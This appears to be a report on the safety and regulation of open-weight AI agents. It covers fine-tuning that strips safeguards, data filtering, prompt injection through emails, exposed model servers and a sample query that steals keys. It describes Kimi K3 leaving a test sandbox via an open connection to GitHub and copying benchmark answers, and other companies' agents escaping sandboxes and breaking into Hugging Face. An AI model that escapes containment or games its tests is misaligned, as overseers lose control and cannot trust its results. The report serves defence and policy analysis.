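Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Tamper resistance can at most make harmful changes harder. That could still deter someone with little time or computing power, but it would do less against the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined. Once one capable person publishes an altered copy, others can use it without having to remove the safeguards themselves.

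### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The second approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some learned from the full collection and others from a version without documents that might help someone develop a biological weapon, but the models were otherwise identical.

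The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further review. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to exclude, using less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total, including much harmless biology.

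The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Many of the original questions were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer was correct 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

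On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning, they matched the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still knew little, and had resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly broke the circuit-breaking defence. Filtering is probably harder to undo than a trained refusal because the attacker has to teach the model a subject rather than uncover what it already knows.

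The attack was not expensive, however. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI allowed its hypothetical attacker. The experiment shows that filtering resists attack much longer than the alternatives, but not what a patient attacker with millions of dollars could do. The models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots or agents. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can do nothing about weights people have already downloaded.

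OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered the training data for hazardous biology and cut several biological datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not undergone the same cuts, and found that gpt-oss did just as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The model could still learn from the remaining data, which may explain why the result differed from that of *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of filtering matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

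### What happens when the model can look things up

A filtered model lacks certain knowledge but can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one twice, once on its own and once with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

This matters a great deal for agents because search results go into the prompt. An agent with a browser can therefore read material that was filtered out of its training data but is still on the web. OpenAI's finding that a browser accounted for much of the improvement in biology is consistent with this.

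Circuit breaking did better here. Models with that defence failed to answer correctly even when given the abstract, apparently because circuit breaking interferes with how they process the subject, wherever the information comes from. The two defences therefore complement each other, since filtering withstands fine-tuning and circuit breaking withstands supplied text. But none of the defences, alone or in combination, held when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the text, which anyone who downloads an open model can do.

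There are two reasons to think filtering still has some value for an agent with web search. First, O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person can too, so the model adds little. This is more convincing for a single fact than for a project in which an agent reads hundreds of pages and combines them, since the reading and combining are much of the work. Second, the researchers' experiment gave the model the right passage and used questions that a non-expert could easily answer with it. An agent has to know what to search for, recognise a good source and notice when a page is wrong. These tasks are harder for a model that was not trained on the subject, though nobody has yet shown how much harder.

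A company that hosts a filtered model can also use the search tool to control what information users can get. It could connect the model to a restricted library for trusted users and block the same material for everyone else. A malicious deployer who self-hosts the agent controls the search tool and will leave the browser on.

### Hacking is the hardest case

The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering training data and external audits especially important techniques for open-weight models. In these audits, outsiders have full access to the weights and can fine-tune them for harm, as OpenAI did. The Institute adds that no current method offers a hard guarantee.

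Several problems with filtering training data remain unsolved. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work when a developer removes an entire field of science or engineering, but it works poorly against narrow scientific topics and against general tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. Filters make more mistakes across many languages, and larger models may learn a subject from the few documents that slip through. A model might also piece together a dangerous ability from individually harmless documents. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

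In the Financial Times, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different objection, that a model that knows nothing about a danger may be too "naive" to notice when somebody is using it maliciously. *Deep Ignorance* offers no easy solution. It also reports an attempt to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false information about biological threats. This had no convincing benefit, and in some cases the models' scores on the dangerous questions went up.

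Cybersecurity is the largest gap for agents with a shell and a network connection. *Deep Ignorance* dealt only with biology, where most users will never miss the excluded documents. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking. To repair a login page, a coding agent has to know how it can fail, and the same knowledge helps the agent break into one. Even if filtering removed that knowledge, the agent could find much of the documentation it needs online and work out some of the rest by trial and error.

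## 2025 and 2026: containment becomes the user's job

Training can't reliably stop a downloaded model from attempting something harmful, so the safety of an open-weight agent depends largely on the system the deployer builds around it. Deployers range from companies with security departments to students with laptops, and all of them can download the same weights.

### How people run open models as agents

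Many people start with a local model server, a program that loads a model's weights on the user's machine and answers requests from other programs. Ollama is a popular free one. Its users mostly download compressed copies of models, which store each weight less precisely and so fit into the memory of an ordinary computer.

The user also needs a harness, such as the open-source OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer or a rented server. The user connects it to a model, open or closed, and to accounts such as email, then gives it instructions through a messaging app. OpenClaw can run shell commands, browse the web and keep working while the user is asleep.

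The largest open models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Business Standard. Even at four bits per weight, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Most people who want such a model have to use an inference provider.

This kind of use is common in the United States. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites figures from OpenRouter, an American service that forwards requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens its American customers requested came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers want to choose between models, so they may not be typical. Its records also leave out everyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

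The tools still run on a machine the deployer chose, so a deployer who uses an inference provider also has to contain the agent.

### Model servers open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to other devices, and can open it to the whole internet. Servers opened this way often have no password.

*Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, describes a 293-day scan for Ollama servers run with Censys, a company that maps machines on the internet. The two companies recorded which servers answered, which models they held and which functions they advertised. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January 2026 that the scan found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. More than 48%, or about 84,000, advertised tool calling.

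The total is cumulative, and far fewer servers were open on any given day. The scans detected 36% of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. If the researchers identified hosts by internet address, as is usual in such scans, they may have counted some home computers several times, because those computers' addresses change. TechInformed mentions a 2025 study in which the network company Cisco used a search engine for connected devices to find just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers. The methods differ too much for the two numbers to show how quickly exposure grew.

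SentinelLABS says the hosts that advertise tool calling can execute code, and considers them the most serious risk it found. This probably overstates what the scan shows. Tool requests have no effect without a harness to carry them out, and the scan could not establish how many of these hosts had one. Many owners may only have downloaded a model that supports tools.

If an exposed server has access to private documents, a stranger can steal information by asking for it. SentinelLABS gives the example "What API keys are mentioned in the codebase?" (API keys are passwords that programs use). A stranger can also use an exposed server to power their own agent, even if the owner never attached a harness. No provider monitors this use, and the owner pays for the electricity.

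Most of the exposed models were small. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K3's. An attacker would get a fairly weak agent from them, though small models keep improving. The study covered only Ollama and missed servers that their owners had kept private. It therefore measures careless exposure and is weak evidence of how many people run open models as agents.

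Getting the owners to close these servers is difficult. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but SentinelLABS found only about a third of the hosts on the largest cloud platforms. Another third were on home and telecom networks, where security teams usually can't do that. The researchers could not determine the network type for 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

### What each protection prevents

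Security agencies and standards bodies have generally advised deployers to assume that an agent will sometimes do the wrong thing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advised designers to limit the damage a misled agent can do. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2025 support this caution. In an agent built on the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack took control in 11% of attempts, and a new attack developed for the test succeeded in 81%.

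OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information among the top risks for programs built on language models. Its 2025 list also includes "excessive agency", which it traces to unnecessary tools, permissions broader than the task needs, and too much freedom to act without approval. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners advised operators of industrial equipment to keep people in charge of important decisions and make sure an AI system can fail safely.

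This advice also applies to closed models, but it matters more to deployers who host their own models, because they have no provider to add safeguards if theirs fail. Eight protections cover most of what they need.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine or account | Access to the deployer's own files and saved passwords | Anything the deployer copies or connects to the agent |
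| Outbound network access denied by default | Sending data to strangers, attacking outside systems | Misuse of the addresses the deployer permits |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Long-term or widespread use of a stolen password | Damage within one service until the credential expires |
| Spending limits | Large bills and purchases | Losses below the limit |
| Human approval for irreversible actions | Payments, deletions and messages that a person recognises as wrong | Errors the person overlooks |
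| Logs the agent cannot alter | Concealment of what happened | The action itself |
| Checked model files | Altered downloads, and files that run hidden code when opened | Faults in the developer's original model |
| A tested way to stop the agent | Further damage after somebody notices | Damage already done |

Suppose a furniture shop with six employees uses an open-weight agent to read suppliers' emails, update the stock list and pay invoices. The agent needs to reach the mail server, the stock system and a payment service, so the owner permits those three addresses and blocks the rest. An intruder takes over a supplier's email account and sends a message with hidden instructions to upload the shop's customer list to a website. The upload fails because the website is not one of the three permitted addresses.

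The agent could still email the customer list to the intruder. Restricting its emails to known suppliers would not help, because the intruder is using a known supplier's account. The owner can better protect the list by giving the agent its own login to the stock system, one that can change quantities but cannot open customer records and that expires each night.

Network limits also do little to stop an agent from learning about its surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute ran OpenClaw in a sandbox with no outside access except to language models, and told it to find out what it could. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, and worked out how part of the institute's cloud systems was set up and a timeline of its research. It found much of this in technical settings that nobody had considered secret.

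The sandbox itself may fail. In March 2026 AISI introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers, a common type of sandbox that shares part of its operating system with the host computer. Running the agent on a separate computer with nothing valuable on it limits what an escape can expose.

Human approval works only if people get few enough requests to read each one. An agent that makes 100,000 tool calls a year makes about 400 each working day, and an employee who has to approve them all will soon stop reading them. If only irreversible calls need approval, and one call in a hundred is irreversible, the employee has four decisions a day. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and amount, since a planted instruction may have influenced the agent's summary.

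Stopping an agent can take more than closing its window. It may have scheduled tasks for later or started other programs, and its credentials keep working until somebody cancels them. The shop's owner should try the full shutdown procedure once before an emergency and check that nothing is still running. Someone also has to notice the problem. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, specialists in defending against agents were surprised that the leading AI companies lacked the internal controls to detect escapes as they happened, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026).

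### What DoorDash told Congress

ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* describes an AI code reviewer used by DoorDash, the American delivery company, that sends simpler work to the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. Two US House committees investigated DoorDash's use of Chinese models as part of a wider inquiry, and their chairmen published a report in November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, DoorDash told the investigators that it had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

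DoorDash said it treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted". In practice, this should mean that ordinary software checks a tool request before carrying it out, much as a website checks what a stranger types into a form. DoorDash also said it checks model files with cryptographic hashes and permits only secure file formats. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash matches the one the developer published, the download is the developer's version, though that version could still contain a backdoor that the developer added or failed to notice. The restriction on formats matters because some older types of model file can run code when a program opens them.

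Finally, DoorDash said it relies on "overlapping guardrails", so that one protection may catch what another misses. Uren finds the company's answers reassuring, and they match the usual advice. But DoorDash was describing itself to investigators, and it gave no figures on how often the protections worked or failed.

### How rare mistakes add up over a year

Some arithmetic shows why a deployer might want protections that overlap. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the furniture shop's agent makes 100,000 tool calls a year, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being out of scope, meaning that it does something the owner did not authorise. On average, the agent will then take five such actions a year. If the calls are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

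1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100,000 ≈ 99%.

If the owner adds a protection that stops 90% of out-of-scope actions, the chance that a given call is out of scope and gets through falls to 1 in 200,000, or an average of one such call every two years. The chance of at least one in a year is still about 39%. A second protection that stops 90% of what remains would reduce that chance to about 5%.

Real agents will often violate the independence assumption, since a single planted email might lead to ten out-of-scope actions in a few minutes. If all such actions came in groups of ten, the average would still be five a year, but the chance of at least one bad episode would be about 39% without any protection. Because the episodes would be rarer but worse, a limit on spending or actions per hour would be especially useful, as it can end an episode partway through.

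The two protections may also fail together. If both depend on the same model to recognise suspicious text, an email that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the second adds much less protection than the calculation suggests. A network block and a spending limit are less likely to share a weakness. A capable agent may also keep trying different routes until one works, so a protection that stops 90% of individual attempts might only delay it.

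The calculation counts actions but doesn't measure how much harm they do. Most out-of-scope actions might be as minor as opening the wrong folder. Narrow permissions limit harm even when they don't reduce the number of mistakes, because an agent that cannot open customer records cannot leak them.

### Kimi K3 finds an open connection

In August 2026 the American security start-up Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a sandbox while Frontier was testing the model's defensive cybersecurity skills. Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, AISI's free software for testing AI models. It expected the sandbox to have no internet access, but according to Business Standard, the sandbox blocked only incoming connections, so programs inside could still send requests out.

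Kimi K3 explored its environment and found it could reach GitHub, a code-sharing site. It downloaded the test's public files and looked up the answers in the included solutions. The model did not exploit an unknown software flaw or break into a third party's systems. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, reports that Frontier's researchers called this specification gaming, or achieving the measured goal in a way the tester did not intend.

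Several early reports gave the impression that the British government had lost control of the model. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, wrote that AISI operated the test environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described a sandbox "from" AISI, and a machine-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) placed the tests in the UK. The Reuters report in Business Standard, *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, was more accurate, describing the environment as "developed by" AISI. AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users of Inspect are responsible for configuring it.

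Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, acknowledged the leak but blamed the model too. He argued that Kimi K3 lacked the internal guardrails that would have kept it from using the leak, and that this made it "a very good hacking model". The incident is weak evidence for that description, since downloading public files takes no hacking skill. It is better evidence that the model will take a shortcut when one is available. How much this shows about the model's restraint depends on whether its instructions prohibited outside help.

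The case also doesn't show that open models are less restrained than closed ones. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reported that their own models left test environments, and some of those models then broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Those models were unreleased, or testers had deliberately lowered their safeguards, so the conditions were different from those in this case.

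Frontier and AISI also disagreed about the software's defaults. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives the fullest account, though it appears to be machine-written and its details deserve some caution. According to the article, Inspect runs a model's tool requests without a sandbox unless the user selects one, and its standard container option blocks internet access unless the user changes the configuration. Frontier said it had used what it understood to be the default for its type of test, while AISI attributed the open connection to specific configuration choices.

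Frontier wants evaluation software to start with the strictest isolation and require users to open connections deliberately. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Frontier also recommends allowing only a few necessary addresses and checking the model's actions as well as its final answer. AISI has a reason to keep Inspect flexible, because some tests measure what a model can do with internet access. Strict defaults would still allow those tests, but users would have to change a setting. Here, a security company believed its sandbox had no outbound connection when it did. A less experienced user could easily make the same mistake, and the simplest way to catch it is to try reaching an outside website from within the sandbox before starting the agent.

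### What small users can manage

Individuals and small firms can realistically take precautions that require a single decision and little upkeep. The furniture shop can run its agent on a spare computer, keep the model server private, and give the agent a new email account instead of the owner's. It can cap its bill from the inference provider and pay suppliers from an account that holds little money. It can download the model from the developer's own page and require approval for payments. None of these steps takes specialist knowledge, but someone has to know they are necessary.

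Precautions that need regular attention are less realistic. Somebody has to revise the list of permitted addresses when a supplier changes its website, read the logs, renew credentials, and test the agent again after an update or further fine-tuning. A firm with no IT staff will probably do these things for a few weeks and then stop. It could pay a specialist company to run the agent, but would lose some of the savings and privacy that made an open model attractive. Small firms also cannot be expected to find a backdoor in a model's weights.

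Larger organisations also struggle with containment. After OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued that an open-weight model from 2025, with a harness built for intrusion, could have done the same. Willison (2026) quotes his view that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". Ptacek had not tested his claim about the 2025 model, but if he is right, small deployers need containment even when they use weaker models.

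Safe defaults would therefore probably do more for small users than a longer list of duties. A harness could start with access to one folder and no network connection except to the model. It could allow new websites one at a time, ask before irreversible actions, keep its log where the agent can't access it, and include a stop button that also cancels the agent's credentials. A few harness makers would build these protections once, and every new user would start with them.

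Ollama's default setting keeps a server private, but it doesn't protect owners who change it. At least tens of thousands opened their servers to the internet, many without a password. The scan by SentinelLABS and Censys could not detect private servers, so the number of owners who kept the default is unknown. A better default would also require a password before the server accepts connections from the internet. SentinelLABS and Censys could measure the effect of such a change by repeating their scan.

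An agent that cannot reach the web is useless for many jobs, and users who meet too many obstacles may switch off all the protections. Letting users approve websites individually reduces that temptation but makes the agent slower to set up. Volunteers maintain many open-source harnesses and may not have time to build and test these protections. Anyone can also publish a version without them, which might become popular because it is more convenient.

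Defaults also cannot restrain someone who wants an agent to attack other people's systems. If the attacker runs the agent on his own hardware, only the defences of the systems he targets can stop it.

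## August 2025 to December 2026: what the law asks of developers, modifiers and users

Legislators have written few rules for the person who connects an open model to a network. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, places most of its duties on developers, at or before release. So do the American state laws that followed. When an agent damages somebody's system, the victim has to rely mostly on older law about negligence, computer crime and defective products.

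### What the EU's open-source exemption removes

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models with about a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, typically reach that figure, so nearly every open model that can run an agent probably qualifies. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

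The Act's term for the developer is "provider", meaning anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must normally write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

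Developers who release a model as open source are exempt from the two documentation duties and do not need a representative. The Commission reasons that open models help research and the economy, and that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because published weights reveal little about the training data.

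Many models that people call open don't qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer may still verify who is downloading the model, sell optional support, and prohibit uses that would seriously endanger the public, provided the restrictions are proportionate.

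### Why the exemption ends for the most capable models

The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. Publishing the weights can replace some paperwork, but it doesn't make a cyberattack less likely. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

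The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

slightly below the threshold. The developer must also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could take this model above it.

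Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a more capable one, makes the threshold less effective because a developer doesn't have to count the computation that trained the more capable model. A distilled model can therefore acquire advanced abilities with less computation counted toward the threshold than a model that learned them from scratch. The Commission can still designate a distilled model below the threshold as a systemic risk, under criteria in the Act that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

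A provider above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission stresses that this standard rises as the leading models improve, so an open model that trails them by several months might escape the duties even if it is more dangerous than any model from the previous year. The evidence on whether a model is among the most advanced can conflict. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 scored close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in an independent British test of cyber abilities. The provider bears the burden of proof and can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The Commission treats those as ways to manage a systemic risk, so the provider of a model that refuses dangerous requests still has to meet the duties.

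Most large developers plan to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers risks including cyberattacks and loss of control. It calls for safeguards robust enough, given how the developer releases the model, to withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. It also calls for developers to protect the weights from theft, but only until they publish them.

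An open-weight developer would struggle to meet the first of these requests with refusals alone, since fine-tuning can remove them. The developer could instead show that the model lacks dangerous abilities even after someone fine-tunes it for harm, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The Commission has not yet had to decide publicly whether such evidence is enough.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

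### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model takes on its provider's duties. The Commission considers that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

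Few people who fine-tune a model come near the one-third limit. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with fine-tuning that took roughly 0.05% of the original computation, judging by the amount of text, which is some 600 times below the limit. Abliteration can take even less. A person can therefore remove all of a model's refusals without becoming its provider under the one-third test, although the Commission could argue that the change in systemic risk was significant in itself.

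The Commission chose a high limit to protect ordinary adaptation. It also argued that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification on that scale would affect systemic risk. This implies that the original developer's risk assessment should cover smaller, more predictable changes, such as removing a model's refusals. SB 1047 also made the original developer responsible for many cheap modifications, which drew strong objections.

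A modifier who crosses the limit only has to document the changes and the new data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

### What deployers have to do

A deployer's duties under the Act depend mainly on what it uses a system for. The strictest apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow its instructions, monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. But a revision of the Act in July 2026 delayed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

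Giving an agent a shell and an internet connection does not by itself make its use high-risk. A company whose agent schedules deliveries will usually have none of these duties, even if the agent has access to every computer in the building. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes have no deployer duties.

Deployers can also become providers of a system, which is a different role from providing the model inside it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that anyone who modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become its provider, and that an agent's intended purpose can be hard to determine. If an office assistant starts ranking job applicants because an employee asked it to, its purpose has changed even though nobody has modified the software.

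Since 2 August 2026, providers of new AI systems that deal directly with people have had to make sure the systems disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's guidance adds that an agent must disclose on whose behalf it is acting. A firm that builds its own agent from a downloaded model and a harness may be the provider, and would then have to make sure the agent's emails to suppliers include these disclosures.

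### Enforcement against developers outside the EU

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek R1 but not gpt-oss, which was released three days after the cutoff.

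The Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in response to the incidents with OpenAI's agents that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

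These powers apply to a developer in China or the United States if it places a model on the EU market. Uploading the weights to a public hub for download in the EU counts, and the developer remains the provider even though another company runs the hub. If a developer clearly excludes the EU but a European company builds the model into a system there, that company becomes the model's provider.

The definition covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include supplying a model for free. Moonshot AI sells access to its models, so publishing one without charge would probably still count. A hobbyist who posts altered models under a pseudonym may fall outside the Act.

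A developer is easier to find when it has a representative in the EU. Open-source developers outside the EU need one only if their model carries systemic risk. The Commission can write to the others, but it would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no European staff, assets or revenue. For a company with European customers, losing that market may be a greater threat than the fine.

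A recall order has even less reach than a fine. The developer could comply by ending its own service in Europe and deleting its files from Hugging Face. A company that merely possesses a copy would not have to delete it, because the rules for general-purpose models bind providers. Testing is easier with open weights, since officials can download a model without the developer's cooperation, but they may lack the staff to do much of it. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

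### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text. The law covers "frontier developers", who have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates.

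| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million |
| What the developer publishes | Copyright policy not necessarily public; summary of training content | Safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially changed model |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
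| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Exemption for open weights | None | None |

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers must report critical incidents and publish a shorter report, but only large developers face the law's civil penalties.

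Open release counts as deployment under SB 53, because "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Publishing weights therefore triggers the transparency report requirement, just as launching a chatbot does. Someone who fine-tunes the model afterwards doesn't become a frontier developer unless that person's own training used more than 10^26 FLOP.

The incident rules can reveal less about openly released models, because a developer has to report an incident only after discovering it and can't monitor self-hosted copies. A cyberattack that an agent carries out without meaningful human supervision also counts as a catastrophe only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control of a model is separately reportable if it kills or injures someone. An agent that wrecks one company's records would normally meet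 neither test.

SB 53 does not require that models remain capable of being shut down. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a 2025 draft would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, but the final text omits this requirement. Nor does the law make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or ones behind the frontier, might become dangerous enough to need further legislation. Many open models could fall into that group.

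New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It still applies to developers that publish their model weights. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure aimed at frontier developers. A company that complies with SB 53 still has to check the other two, because SB 53 overrides only the rules of California's cities and counties.

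### Negligence and computer crime

None of these laws compensates a business whose systems an agent has damaged. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The usual claim is therefore negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises.

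A deployer is the most natural defendant because it chose the agent's tools and permissions, and it can't easily blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own false statements. California's AB 316 goes further. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

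Criminal law is harder to apply because most computer-crime offences depend on what a person intended. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain access and knowledge that it is unauthorised, and a 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access. Someone who instructs an agent to break into a company's computers meets these tests, just like someone who types the commands. A user who gives the agent a harmless task probably doesn't, even if the agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

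A user who suspects what the agent will do and lets it continue falls between these cases. Some offences cover recklessness, but usually recklessness about damage that follows deliberate access, so a prosecutor may still have to prove that a person meant the access to happen.

Publishing a model is unlikely to be a crime in itself. The EU directive covers tools that someone designs or adapts primarily for computer crime and supplies with the intent that others use them for it. A general coding model doesn't fit this description, but a variant fine-tuned for intrusion and advertised to criminals by its creator might.

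### Licences and product liability

Licences protect developers mainly from claims by their users. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that offers the software "as is" and excludes liability as far as the law allows. A company that downloads the model accepts those terms, but if an agent built on the model damages someone else's server, the server's owner has not agreed to them.

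Some licences also prohibit hacking or other harmful uses. The developer can sue over a breach if it finds the offender, but it may struggle to prove it has an enforceable right, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. A victim of the misuse usually can't enforce the licence.

The new EU Product Liability Directive gives some victims a stronger claim. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability through a licence.

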